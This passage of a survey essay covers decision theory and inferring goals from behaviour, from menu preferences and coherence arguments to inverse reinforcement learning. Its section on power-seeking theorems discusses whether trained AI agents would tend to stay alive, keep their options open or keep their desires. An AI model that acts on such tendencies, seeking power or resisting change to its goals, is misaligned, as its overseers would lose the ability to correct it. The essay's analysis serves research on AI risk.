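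This advantage is lost if keeping a and b open lowers the agent's payoff. Suppose it does so by 3.5 units under either taste, on the original scale. She would then average 6.5, still better than the 6 from c. Doubling the first taste's numbers also doubles the reduction under that taste, so keeping both options open would average 9.75, and she would do better to choose a, which averages 10.

Her choices between menus are not enough to reveal the common scale, because doubling the first taste's numbers affects those choices in the same way as raising its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that existing models of such choices could not separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. Ahn and Sarver separate them by also using what she later chooses from the menus. If she takes a from the menu of a and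 b half the time, we can conclude that the tastes were equally likely. If she would also have chosen a over c in advance, she must have given the first taste at least one and a half times the weight it has on the original scale.

This method works only if she correctly foresees what she might choose. Ahn and Sarver can test that too, since someone who values having salad on the menu should sometimes order it, and someone who unexpectedly orders fish may have had a taste she did not foresee. However, the scale Ahn and Sarver recover is the one she was already using, so it cannot help her decide how much weight each possible taste deserves.

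Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show that a diner's choices between menus may not reveal which future tastes she has in mind. Suppose there are three dishes and she prefers longer menus to shorter ones. She could have in mind three possible tastes, each with a favourite dish and indifferent between the other two, but three tastes that are never indifferent between dishes would explain her preference equally well. An observer can tell these explanations apart by adding menus that contain lotteries, if he assumes that each future taste obeys expected utility theory. But a friend helping her choose a restaurant can recommend the longer menu without knowing which explanation is right.

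The friend does need to know that the coffee drinker would be happy to act on whatever taste she turns out to have. Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's assumption that more options never make a menu worse, because people sometimes expect to be tempted. If the coffee drinker wants to cut down on sugar, she may prefer a café that has none. She wants to avoid acting on one of her future tastes, and we would have to know which one to advise her.

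### Paul on goals we can learn only by choosing

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that many important choices do not let people learn what they want before choosing, as a diner can before ordering. A woman deciding whether to have her first child cannot know what it will be like for her until she has one, and having one may also change what she cares about. Paul compares her to someone with a chance to become a vampire. All the vampires that person knows say they love it, but they may love it only because they are vampires.

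Paul argues that if the woman wants to choose based on what each life would be like for her, she cannot follow the usual advice to maximise expected utility, because she has no way to assign a utility to being a parent. Other people can tell her how happy parents are on average, but Paul thinks this is a poor substitute for knowing how she herself would find it. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become, or decline it because they don't want to find out.

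The decision theorist Richard Pettigrew replied that the woman can treat her own utilities as uncertain. She doesn't have to know what parenthood is worth to her, as long as she can say how likely the various values are. Testimony and statistics, especially from people like her, are useful evidence for this. Suppose she thinks parenthood is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and remaining childless is worth 6 in either case. Parenthood then has an expected value of 5, so she should remain childless.

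Pettigrew's reply refutes the claim that not knowing one's utilities makes expected utility theory useless. We often have to estimate how much we will like something, and we can do so carefully or carelessly. But these utilities are the numbers for options a and c, so the same problem arises when the possible values belong to two different sets of tastes. Doubling the numbers for the set that favours parenthood then reverses the recommendation. Statistics about happy parents would help someone deciding whether to have a child estimate how likely each set is. They would give her a common scale only if she already accepted some measure, such as reported happiness, as a fair way to compare the two sets, and whether to accept it is partly a question about what she values.

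She also can't avoid the problem by keeping her options open. Flexibility helped the diner because she was going to learn her taste before ordering. If the woman waits a year, she can still have a child, but she won't have learned what being a parent is like. Looking after a nephew for a fortnight might teach her something, though Paul would doubt it could teach her enough. If she has no common scale and neither option is better under every taste she might have, her goals don't determine which to choose, and an observer would have no grounds for calling either choice a mistake. The observer could still criticise how she carries out her choice, for instance if she decides to have a child and then makes no preparations.

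## Whether consistency rules anything out once any goal is allowed

A woman who decides to have a child and then makes no preparations seems to have failed at something. But an observer could say she wanted to make that decision and then do nothing about it, in which case she succeeded. If he is willing to attribute any goal at all, he can excuse everyone this way and can no longer call anyone's behaviour inconsistent.

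Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who objected to Thornley's post, had raised this problem some years earlier. Some people working on AI safety had argued that a highly intelligent machine would look like a maximiser of expected utility, and that such machines are dangerous. Shah replied that everything looks like a maximiser of expected utility if we choose the utility function to fit its behaviour. Knowing that a machine maximises something therefore gives us no reason to fear it.

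### Shah's construction

Take an agent whose policy we know completely, so that we can say what it would do after any series of events. Let h be the history so far and a an action it might take next. Shah defines a utility function for the agent as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of these numbers over time. Following its policy scores 1 at every step, and no action ever scores more, so the policy achieves the highest possible total. Suppose a robot twitches left, then left again, then right, scoring 3 under its own function. If it had picked up a hammer at the second step, it would have scored 0 for that step and at most 2 overall. We could write such a function for a thermostat, or for the chess player, whatever move she made.

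Such a function does not help predict the robot's next twitch. It also gives a mathematical form to Korsgaard's worry that the smoker could never fail to pursue her goal.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this because most of them concern lotteries, and someone watching the robot in a predictable world never sees it choose between lotteries. He sees only one history happen. If he ranks that history above all the others, his ranking is transitive, and the other axioms have nothing to exclude. The theorem therefore does not show that the robot has a ranking in any ordinary sense. Shah thinks it is still useful to someone who already has beliefs and a ranking of outcomes and wants to know how to choose under risk.

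Shah also argues that an intelligent machine need not have goals. It could contain an accurate model of the future and never consult it when acting. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but this depends on what people choose to build, and no theorem about preferences implies it. He expects a machine with an explicitly stored utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

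### Places and journeys

Shah's function can depend on every detail of the history, so a natural remedy is to allow only preferences about something simpler. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, considered this remedy using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In the example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

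Under Ngo's first definition, outcomes are states, which describe the world at a single moment. The traveller's state can be defined as the city she is in and the money she has. She paid to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. Her preferences form a cycle, and she has $150 less than when she started.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that people often pay to fly to Paris and then pay again to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited them. Outcomes can be defined as whole trajectories, from the first state and action to the last. The round trip is then one outcome and staying at home is another, and the traveller may simply have preferred the trip to the money.

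The second definition is fairer to the traveller, but it never lets an observer criticise an agent from her behaviour alone. Only one trajectory ever happens, and the observer can always suppose that the agent ranked it first. He might find an inconsistency by asking how she would rank journeys she did not make, since her answers could form a cycle.

We might therefore insist on the first definition and say that rational preferences concern states. Ngo objects that this would exclude ordinary goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. We couldn't tell from the state of the world at any one moment whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note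 while falsely believing that he had played the rest. People who care about keeping their promises also care about what happened before. Tenenbaum's writer, who worked on her book for ten years, is another example.

The first definition also misses some agents it should rule out. If the traveller is completely indifferent to where she is and how much money she has, nothing she does is a mistake. Ngo suggests ruling out preferences with too much indifference, but he admits that somebody would have to decide how much is too much. An observer who does not know the traveller's beliefs could also excuse her by supposing that, on each leg, she thought a friend was waiting in the next city. We could require her beliefs to be reasonable, but there is no agreed account of which beliefs are.

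Strictly speaking, she never returns to the state she left, because she is a few hours older, may be sunburnt, and remembers the trip. We usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we suspect that her preferences are inconsistent, although she now remembers refusing. But no axiom requires her to ignore that difference. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor basis for predicting behaviour, and he prefers to speak of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

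### Differences that justify a preference

Whether the traveller is incoherent depends on how we individuate outcomes, meaning when we count two outcomes as the same. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, examines several proposed rules for this, starting with one from John Broome. The cycle of home, Rome and mountaineering that Gustafsson discussed comes from Broome, who calls the traveller Maurice. If we split staying at home into a cowardly version, where the alternative is mountaineering, and an innocent one, Maurice ranks innocent home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then cowardly home, so his preferences no longer form a cycle.

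Unfortunately, we can make anyone's cyclic preferences consistent in the same way, by splitting an option according to the alternative on offer. Filipović describes an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. We can split Fiat into Fiat-instead-of-Renault, which he ranks first, and Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen, which he ranks last. The same method removes any other cycle of three.

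Broome's rule is that two outcomes are different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise they count as the same outcome, and the agent must be indifferent between them. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may treat his two versions of staying at home as different outcomes. The name of the rejected company doesn't affect the value of a Fiat share, so Herb may not use it to distinguish outcomes, and his preferences remain cyclic. The traveller's case depends on what she got from the trip. If she enjoyed the view from the train, being in San Francisco after the trip is a different outcome from never having left.

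This rule gives consistency some content again, but only by adding a judgement about what people may rationally care about. Broome used this as an argument against followers of Hume who say that no preference is irrational by itself and that only combinations of preferences can be. Their requirement of consistency is empty unless they merge some outcomes, and merging any means telling people not to have certain preferences.

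It can be hard to judge whether a reason is good enough to split an outcome. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice is not afraid of seeming a coward, but he would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down the real ones. If feeling silly is a good enough reason, it is unclear why Herb's hatred is not. If it isn't, the rule requires Maurice to ignore something that matters to him, and he may reasonably ask why he should.

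One could answer that Herb is different because he wants only a higher return, which the pairing of the shares doesn't affect. This is a good answer, but it relies on knowing what Herb wants. If we have only his choices to go on, they suggest that he cares about something besides the return.

Dreier tried to identify inconsistent preferences without judging anyone's concerns. He noticed that fine descriptions create pairs of outcomes that nobody could choose between. Maurice cannot choose between mountaineering and innocently staying at home, since staying at home is innocent only when the alternative is Rome. But he can imagine the comparison. He ranks innocently staying at home above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer innocently staying at home to mountaineering. If he does not, his preferences are inconsistent even under the finer description.

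Filipović replies that Herb could easily pass this test by having the right imaginary preferences, and we would still find his choices circular. The complaint is fair if the test is meant to identify everyone who is irrational. Still, Dreier shows that transitivity is not completely empty when options are finely described, since a person could fail the test. But someone who only watches Maurice can't apply it, because it concerns choices Maurice will never face.

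Another response is to describe outcomes fully from the start, as defenders of decision theory often do when they answer Sen's menu cases. Mamou, a philosopher whose view Filipović discusses, thinks decision theory assumes that the description already includes everything relevant to the agent, and that whether it does is a question for some other theory. This division is sensible, and it stops people from inventing new distinctions after the event. But it doesn't help an observer with Herb, who evidently finds the pairing of shares relevant.

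Fine descriptions also weaken the best-known argument for transitivity. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to cancel Rome and stay at home. A trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time to go. He has paid three times to end up with the trip he started with, although his ranking of finely described outcomes is transitive.

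Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, because the trader's last offer spoils the outcome Maurice had just paid for. He compares what the trader does to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knows nothing Maurice doesn't know, and that if transitivity is supposed to protect people from such traders, it should protect Maurice from this one. He concludes that money pumps support transitivity only when outcomes are described as things people can exchange, like the bags of fruit. But preferences as reasonable as Maurice's violate transitivity when outcomes are described that way.

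Filipović proposes keeping the coarse descriptions and accepting that transitivity is not a universal requirement. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one offered and never go round in a circle. But an observer who sees a cycle would still have to decide whether it is reasonable.

### What training and selection reward

Yudkowsky thinks these freedoms have little to do with the agents we are likely to meet. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the score depends on outcomes, a system that spends resources going in circles will do worse than one that does not, and training will tend to eliminate the circling. He believes natural selection has done the same to animals, which is why most of them behave as if they had ranked desires.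 Few circling animals would have survived, so it is no objection that we could describe such an animal as one that loves circles.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that this argument has two parts and that Shah's critics tend to leave out the first. We first need a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes. Only then can we infer that a highly competent agent will pursue them consistently. Byrnes accepts that training on later results could supply the reason, and that developers already train systems this way. But that is a claim about how developers train systems, and people can dispute it without disputing any theorem.

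His example is a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They all care about making the prices match their favourite funny numbers, not about finishing with a lot of pretend money, so they will buy and sell at absurd prices. Anyone who expected them to trade coherently would be wrong, and would see easy profits everywhere.

Someone replied to Byrnes that these students would soon run out of money and leave the market to classmates who trade more carefully. This may well be true, and it supports Yudkowsky's prediction about which traders we will see after an hour. But it does not show that the bankrupt students made a mistake, because they spent money they did not want to get the numbers they wanted.

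A commenter on Ngo's argument suggested counting two histories as the same outcome unless some process that shapes agents, such as training or evolution, is likely to distinguish them. No such process distinguishes one random order of a robot's twitches from another, so we could not defend the twitching as consistent by saying that the robot wanted that exact order. Like Broome's rule, this merges enough outcomes to make consistency a real constraint, and it doesn't require a theory of what is good.

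The suggestion is a promising way to predict what trained agents will do. It is less suitable for judging them, because it relies on distinctions that matter to the trainer but may not matter to the agent. For example, a robot that has come to want a particular order of twitches may disappoint its trainer while doing exactly what it wants.

Grace defends a different link between coherence and behaviour. She argues that an agent is coherent only if a utility function fits its actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. She imagines a program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for no more than she could have had for $5. We could explain these choices by saying that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually wants her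 to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares two deals, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, and the people who built it have a reason to change it.

Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they settle their argument.

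Her argument answers Shah for agents with this kind of inner life. She admits it is unclear what should count as a preference in a machine, and that an agent without anything like preferences may face no such pressure. She also guesses that agents who remove their inconsistencies will usually end up with ordinary goals. For example, someone who sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring deeply about making trades in one particular order. This is plausible, but she offers it only as a hypothesis, and she notes that the pressure has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

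### Counting the goals

Grace also objects that Shah's argument is about what is possible, when we usually want to know what is likely. Every action may be best for some goal, but one action may be best for many more goals than another. In that case, we could learn something from the fact that an agent is pursuing a goal, even if we don't know which one.

Suppose going left leads to outcome A, and going right leads to a further choice between B and C. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we treat each outcome as equally likely to be her favourite. She will go right if her favourite is B or C, which has a probability of 2/3. This result doesn't depend on how strongly agents tend to prefer one outcome to another. Any three different utilities can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways, and in four of them B or C gets the highest.

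Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in 2021. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes their model, in which an agent moves forever among a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, later rewards count for less, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted total. Turner and colleagues compared goals by swapping values between outcomes, as in the six assignments above. In the environments their theorems cover, most reward functions favour keeping options open, which they treat as a form of power.

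Turner later extended this from utility functions to coherent preferences. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each coherent set of preferences corresponds to a utility function, and relabelling the outcomes changes both in the same way. So where Turner's theorems apply, learning that an agent has coherent preferences is some evidence that it would rather stay alive and keep its options open.

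However, the odds depend on what we count as an outcome. Suppose the agent can reach A by road or by river. If she might care which route she takes, there are two outcomes on the left and two on the right, and the odds are even. More routes tilt them further:

| Routes to A that count as different outcomes | Chance that her favourite is on the left | Chance that her favourite is on the right |
|---|---|---|
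| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 10 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The landscape is the same in every row, and the rows vary only in which differences we think she might care about. Anybody who likes A by road will probably like it by river too, so it is reasonable to object that the routes should not count as separate chances for the left to win. But this objection relies on an assumption about what she wants, and we were trying to avoid such assumptions.

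If outcomes are complete histories, the advantage can disappear. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions at each of ten steps in a predictable world. There are 1,024 possible histories, and 512 of them begin with each action. If we treat every history as equally likely to be her favourite, she is equally likely to begin with either action, even if one of them locks her in a cell where she can only sit or stand for the other nine steps. Turner accepts that when preferences range over complete histories of actions and observations, we can infer nothing from their coherence about how the agent will behave. Shah's utility function ranges over such histories, so the reply from probability works only if we have already ruled out functions of this kind or assumed they are unlikely.

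Tarsney tries to assume as little about goals as possible. His agent maximises expected utility in a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of three or more outcomes. He calls her utility function random if it comes from a probability distribution with three properties. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. Every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing hers. There is no chance that she values all outcomes equally. The third property excludes Ngo's indifferent traveller, whom Tarsney would regard as having no goals to pursue.

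Tarsney then defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. If one path offers every lottery that another does, and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to take it. She is practically certain to take it if, whatever her goal, she can improve on any lottery the other path offers by shifting a little probability towards an outcome she likes. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices seldom meet these conditions, because most of them close off some possibilities while opening others.

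He also proves that no measure of power can rank all situations and still predict the choices of every such agent. His proof uses a case that we can work through with four outcomes. Under the first option, the agent crosses out one outcome and gets each of the others with a probability of 1/3. Under the second, she picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6. Her expected utility depends on how easily pleased she is:

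| What she wants | Cross out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except one outcome (utility 0 for that one, 1 for the rest) | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome only (utility 1 for that one, 0 for the rest) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent should take the first option if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please. Tarsney's three conditions don't specify which kind of agent is more common, so we can't infer from them which option a random agent will probably choose. He thinks his results are more informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. But he notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough.

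Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from different assumptions and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world could be. We don't know these numbers, but he assumes that we give each the same expected value, that we think each is as likely to be above that value as below it by any given amount, and that learning one would not change our beliefs about the others. He usually treats Sia's choice as part of the world, since she might care about it. He points out that an agent who wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to take a break to acquire resources.

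Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, but some acts can still be more likely than others to be her favourite. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome and another could lead to any of a hundred. The first might suit her desires very well or very badly, while the second is more likely to average out near the middle. Gallow shows that, if the numbers also follow a common bell curve, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be her favourite. In a choice among three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being her favourite.

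He also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose any one of four others tomorrow. If her desires for the five prizes come from the same distribution, she will wait with probability 4/5, because today's prize has only a one in five chance of being her favourite. By similar reasoning, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them in some simple cases.

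Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, Sia is more likely to choose roulette if her desires are random.

A critic of a draft of the paper objected that the comparison between two acts is the wrong one. If Sia has ten complete plans, and nine begin by improving technology, there may be a nine in ten chance that the best plan begins that way, even if any two plans are equally likely to suit her better. The objection is correct about this example, and Gallow's own result about waiting for prizes has the same structure. But how many plans begin in a given way depends on the decision and on which differences between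 plans we count.

In a discussion of the draft, Gallow said that critics should object to his way of spreading probability over desires, and asked what distribution they would use instead. The challenge is reasonable, because those who say that most goals favour power need to explain what they mean by "most". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports his view that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about what agents are like. It adds that we have to know how an agent learns, and in what environment, before we can use a claim about most goals to predict what that agent will do. For instance, if we know that someone trained a robot to fetch coffee, we no longer have any reason to treat its goal as a random draw.

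## Whether behaviour can reveal both goals and rationality

When nobody knows what an agent was built or trained to do, an observer may try to infer its goal from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of computer methods that use an agent's behaviour to estimate its reward function, which is a numerical statement of its goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, in which researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery.

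Methods that infer goals from behaviour usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. On that assumption, a driver who takes the long coast road home every evening must like the coast or dislike something about the short road. But she may never have learned that the short road exists, or she may take the coast road out of habit.

### The woman who always picks tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle both what someone wants and how well she pursues it. They divide an agent into two parts. Her reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. Her planner p turns those numbers into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, biases and bad habits. Together they produce her policy π, a complete rule for what she does in each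 situation:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only the agent's policy. To make his task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that he already knows the whole policy. He then looks for pairs of planner and reward function that would produce it.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The observer therefore cannot rule out any goal, and can rule out a planner only if no reward function would make it produce π.

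Consider a woman who takes tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Value of tea to her | Value of coffee to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher value |
| She wants to avoid tea and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower value |
| She has a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values are |

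Suppose a guest always chooses tea over coffee. She might prefer tea and choose what she prefers, dislike tea and choose what she dislikes, or have no preference and choose tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, but serving her tea would help her in the first case, harm her in the second and make no difference in the third. Habit is also compatible with any other preference, so she could choose tea out of habit even if she prefers coffee.

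Watching her for longer would not tell the host whether she wants tea. He might see her cross town for tea, pay double for it, or tell her friends how much she likes it. But a woman with the opposite wants, who always did the worst thing by her own standards, would do all of this too. She would even say that she liked tea if saying so got her another cup. Her answers are part of her policy, so asking her only gives the host more behaviour to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this ambiguity differs from others in the field, which an observer can remove by watching an agent in enough different environments.

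The ambiguity can be costly for someone who wants to act on her behalf. Regret is the difference between the best result he could have achieved, by her reward function, and the result he did achieve. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy ρ the helper might follow,

max_R Reg(ρ, R) ≥ ½ · max_{ρ′, R} Reg(ρ′, R)

Whatever the host does, his regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that he cannot rule out. Suppose that one drink is worth 1 to the woman and the other −1, and the host doesn't know which is which. If he serves the wrong drink, his regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. If he tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average and his regret is 1, which is half the worst case. Favouring either drink would increase his regret if she wanted the other. So if he wants to minimise his worst-case regret, he should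 ignore everything he has seen her do.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

It seems needlessly complicated to say that the woman hates tea and gets everything wrong. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this reply, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

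A program that generates a planner and a reward function needs only a little more code to generate the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy. But we can start from the policy and construct each of the three explanations with a few extra lines. For the habit, we add a planner that ignores its input and a reward function that is 0 everywhere. For the woman who chooses well, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, as Shah did for his twitching robot, and add a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. For the woman who chooses badly, we put a minus sign in front of both that planner and that reward function. All three explanations are close to the minimum length.

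Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The first looks like an ordinary desire when the only choice is between tea and coffee. Applied to a person's whole life, it means that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.

A more realistic explanation also has a reversed version. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged. Even if a preference for simplicity led the observer to the woman's true goals and biases, it would give him almost no reason to prefer them to their exact opposites, because the reversed pair needs only two more minus signs.

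Armstrong and Mindermann found that other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because suitable versions of the degenerate pairs also run quickly. Limiting the complexity of the goal alone, or of the planner alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but one could build others that divide the complexity in any proportion.

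A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stood for the woman's true goals and planner, and every other pair of goals and planner required an enormous program. In that language the simplest explanation would be the right one. The paper's results therefore apply only to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum. The paper acknowledges that nobody has settled what makes a programming language reasonable.

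They also conjecture that any realistic account of a person's goals and biases is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to include, for example, the reason irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker, because a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. If a brain really contains something like goals and a fallible planner, describing them might be the shortest way to describe what the person does. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they have to generate the policy first.

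One could also use the conjecture's reasoning to argue that physicists can't discover the laws of nature, since it is easy to turn a complete record of events into the "law" that those events happen. But the problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, and physics has no equally troubling counterpart. A physicist can ignore two minus signs that cancel out because they don't change her predictions, but the host can't ignore a reversed goal, because whether to serve tea depends on what the guest wants.

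### Assuming that people choose fairly well

The usual remedy is to assume a planner. Under noisy rationality, which the mouse in the corridor also followed, people are more likely to take an option the better it is for them. With two drinks and a rationality parameter β,

ln(P(tea) / P(coffee)) = β · (u(tea) − u(coffee))

If a woman takes tea 80% of the time and we set β at 1, tea is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units more to her than coffee. A negative β would reverse the preference, as it did for the mouse, so we have to assume that β is positive to use this method.

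Some ambiguity remains even if we know her planner, her beliefs and how heavily she discounts the future. Suppose each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by γ. We can choose any function h of her situation and replace her reward function r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s is her present situation, a is her action and s′ is the situation that follows. This change never affects her behaviour in the same environment.

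For example, let γ be 0.9, and let h be 10 in a café and 0 everywhere else. Compared with the original woman, the new woman gets 9 extra units when she sets out for the café and loses 10 when she leaves it one step later. At home, she discounts that loss to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two changes cancel and both women visit the café equally often.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that no amount of data from one environment can remove this ambiguity, even when the planner is known and noisily rational. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a more general mathematical setting. It shows that the only other thing behaviour in a fixed environment cannot determine is the rewards in situations that never arise.

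This is a milder problem than the reversed goals, because an adviser can recommend the same actions to both women. But his advice may be wrong if the environment changes. Suppose roadworks turn people back half the time. The woman who enjoys setting out still gains 9 units each time, but she now loses only 4.5 on average from having to leave. She might therefore set out on days when the other woman would stay at home.

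Rawat and Rust discuss two ways to remove the ambiguity. One is to observe the same person in two environments that work differently enough, which determines her rewards up to a constant. The other is to assume we know the reward for one action in each situation. With ten situations and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Knowing one reward in each situation leaves 30 unknowns. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed rewards are wrong, the estimates will be wrong too, even though they fit the behaviour perfectly.

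### Learning from mistakes

People also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who understands these mistakes may learn more from them than from perfect choices. A perfect chooser who prefers tea to coffee takes tea every time, however strong her preference. A noisy chooser with β = 1 takes tea about 52% of the time if she values it 0.1 units more than coffee and 95% of the time if she values it 3 units more, so an observer can estimate the strength of her preference from how often she errs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some cases an observer can learn nothing from perfect choices about which of many possible reward functions a person has, but can identify it completely from noisy ones.

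They found a similar effect in simulations of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed he preferred. One who planned only three steps ahead merged normally unless he cared so much about speed that he tried to overtake by going off the road. An observer had to identify the driver's reward function from four possibilities, scored on a measure where lower is better and a random guess gets ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The observer scored 1.383 with the far-sighted driver, having learned almost nothing, and 0.690 with the short-sighted one, which is about the score for narrowing the four possibilities to two.

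Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random environments. With enough data, seven of them revealed more about the reward function than perfectly rational choices did, at least at some level of severity. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

These benefits depend on modelling the errors correctly. When the observer treated a systematic error as random noise, he could do worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his initial beliefs. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a larger one further away. An observer who thinks she sees both will conclude that the larger one is not worth much more to her. Knowing the kind of error was often enough, even when the observer didn't know its exact strength.

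This research used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that to check the method on real people, they would already have to know those people's goals, which they could learn only by making further assumptions about how people err. Their results are good evidence that irrational behaviour can be informative, but don't show how to find the right model of a real person's errors.

More recent work uses richer models of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. A model that keeps its money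 may be selfish, or it may have failed to consider later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weight each model gave to factors such as its own payoff and the environment, along with its tendencies to plan only one step ahead, repeat its last action or choose at random.

This joint estimate predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. That is a good reason to allow for errors when predicting what a language model will do. It is weaker evidence that the estimated preferences are the true ones, since reversing both the preferences and the planner would give the same predictions. Abels and colleagues had excluded this reversed explanation before looking at any choices, because none of the errors they list would make a model aim for what it likes least.

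### Experiments, known goals and inner workings

An observer might hope to do better by intervening. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked when an observer who sees only a person's choices can tell whether she is biased. Suppose a woman tries two unfamiliar cafés many times. The first serves a good cup of tea 80% of the time and the second 40%. She recognises every good cup but mistakes half the bad ones for good. She will therefore judge the tea good 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% of the time at the first café and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% at the second.

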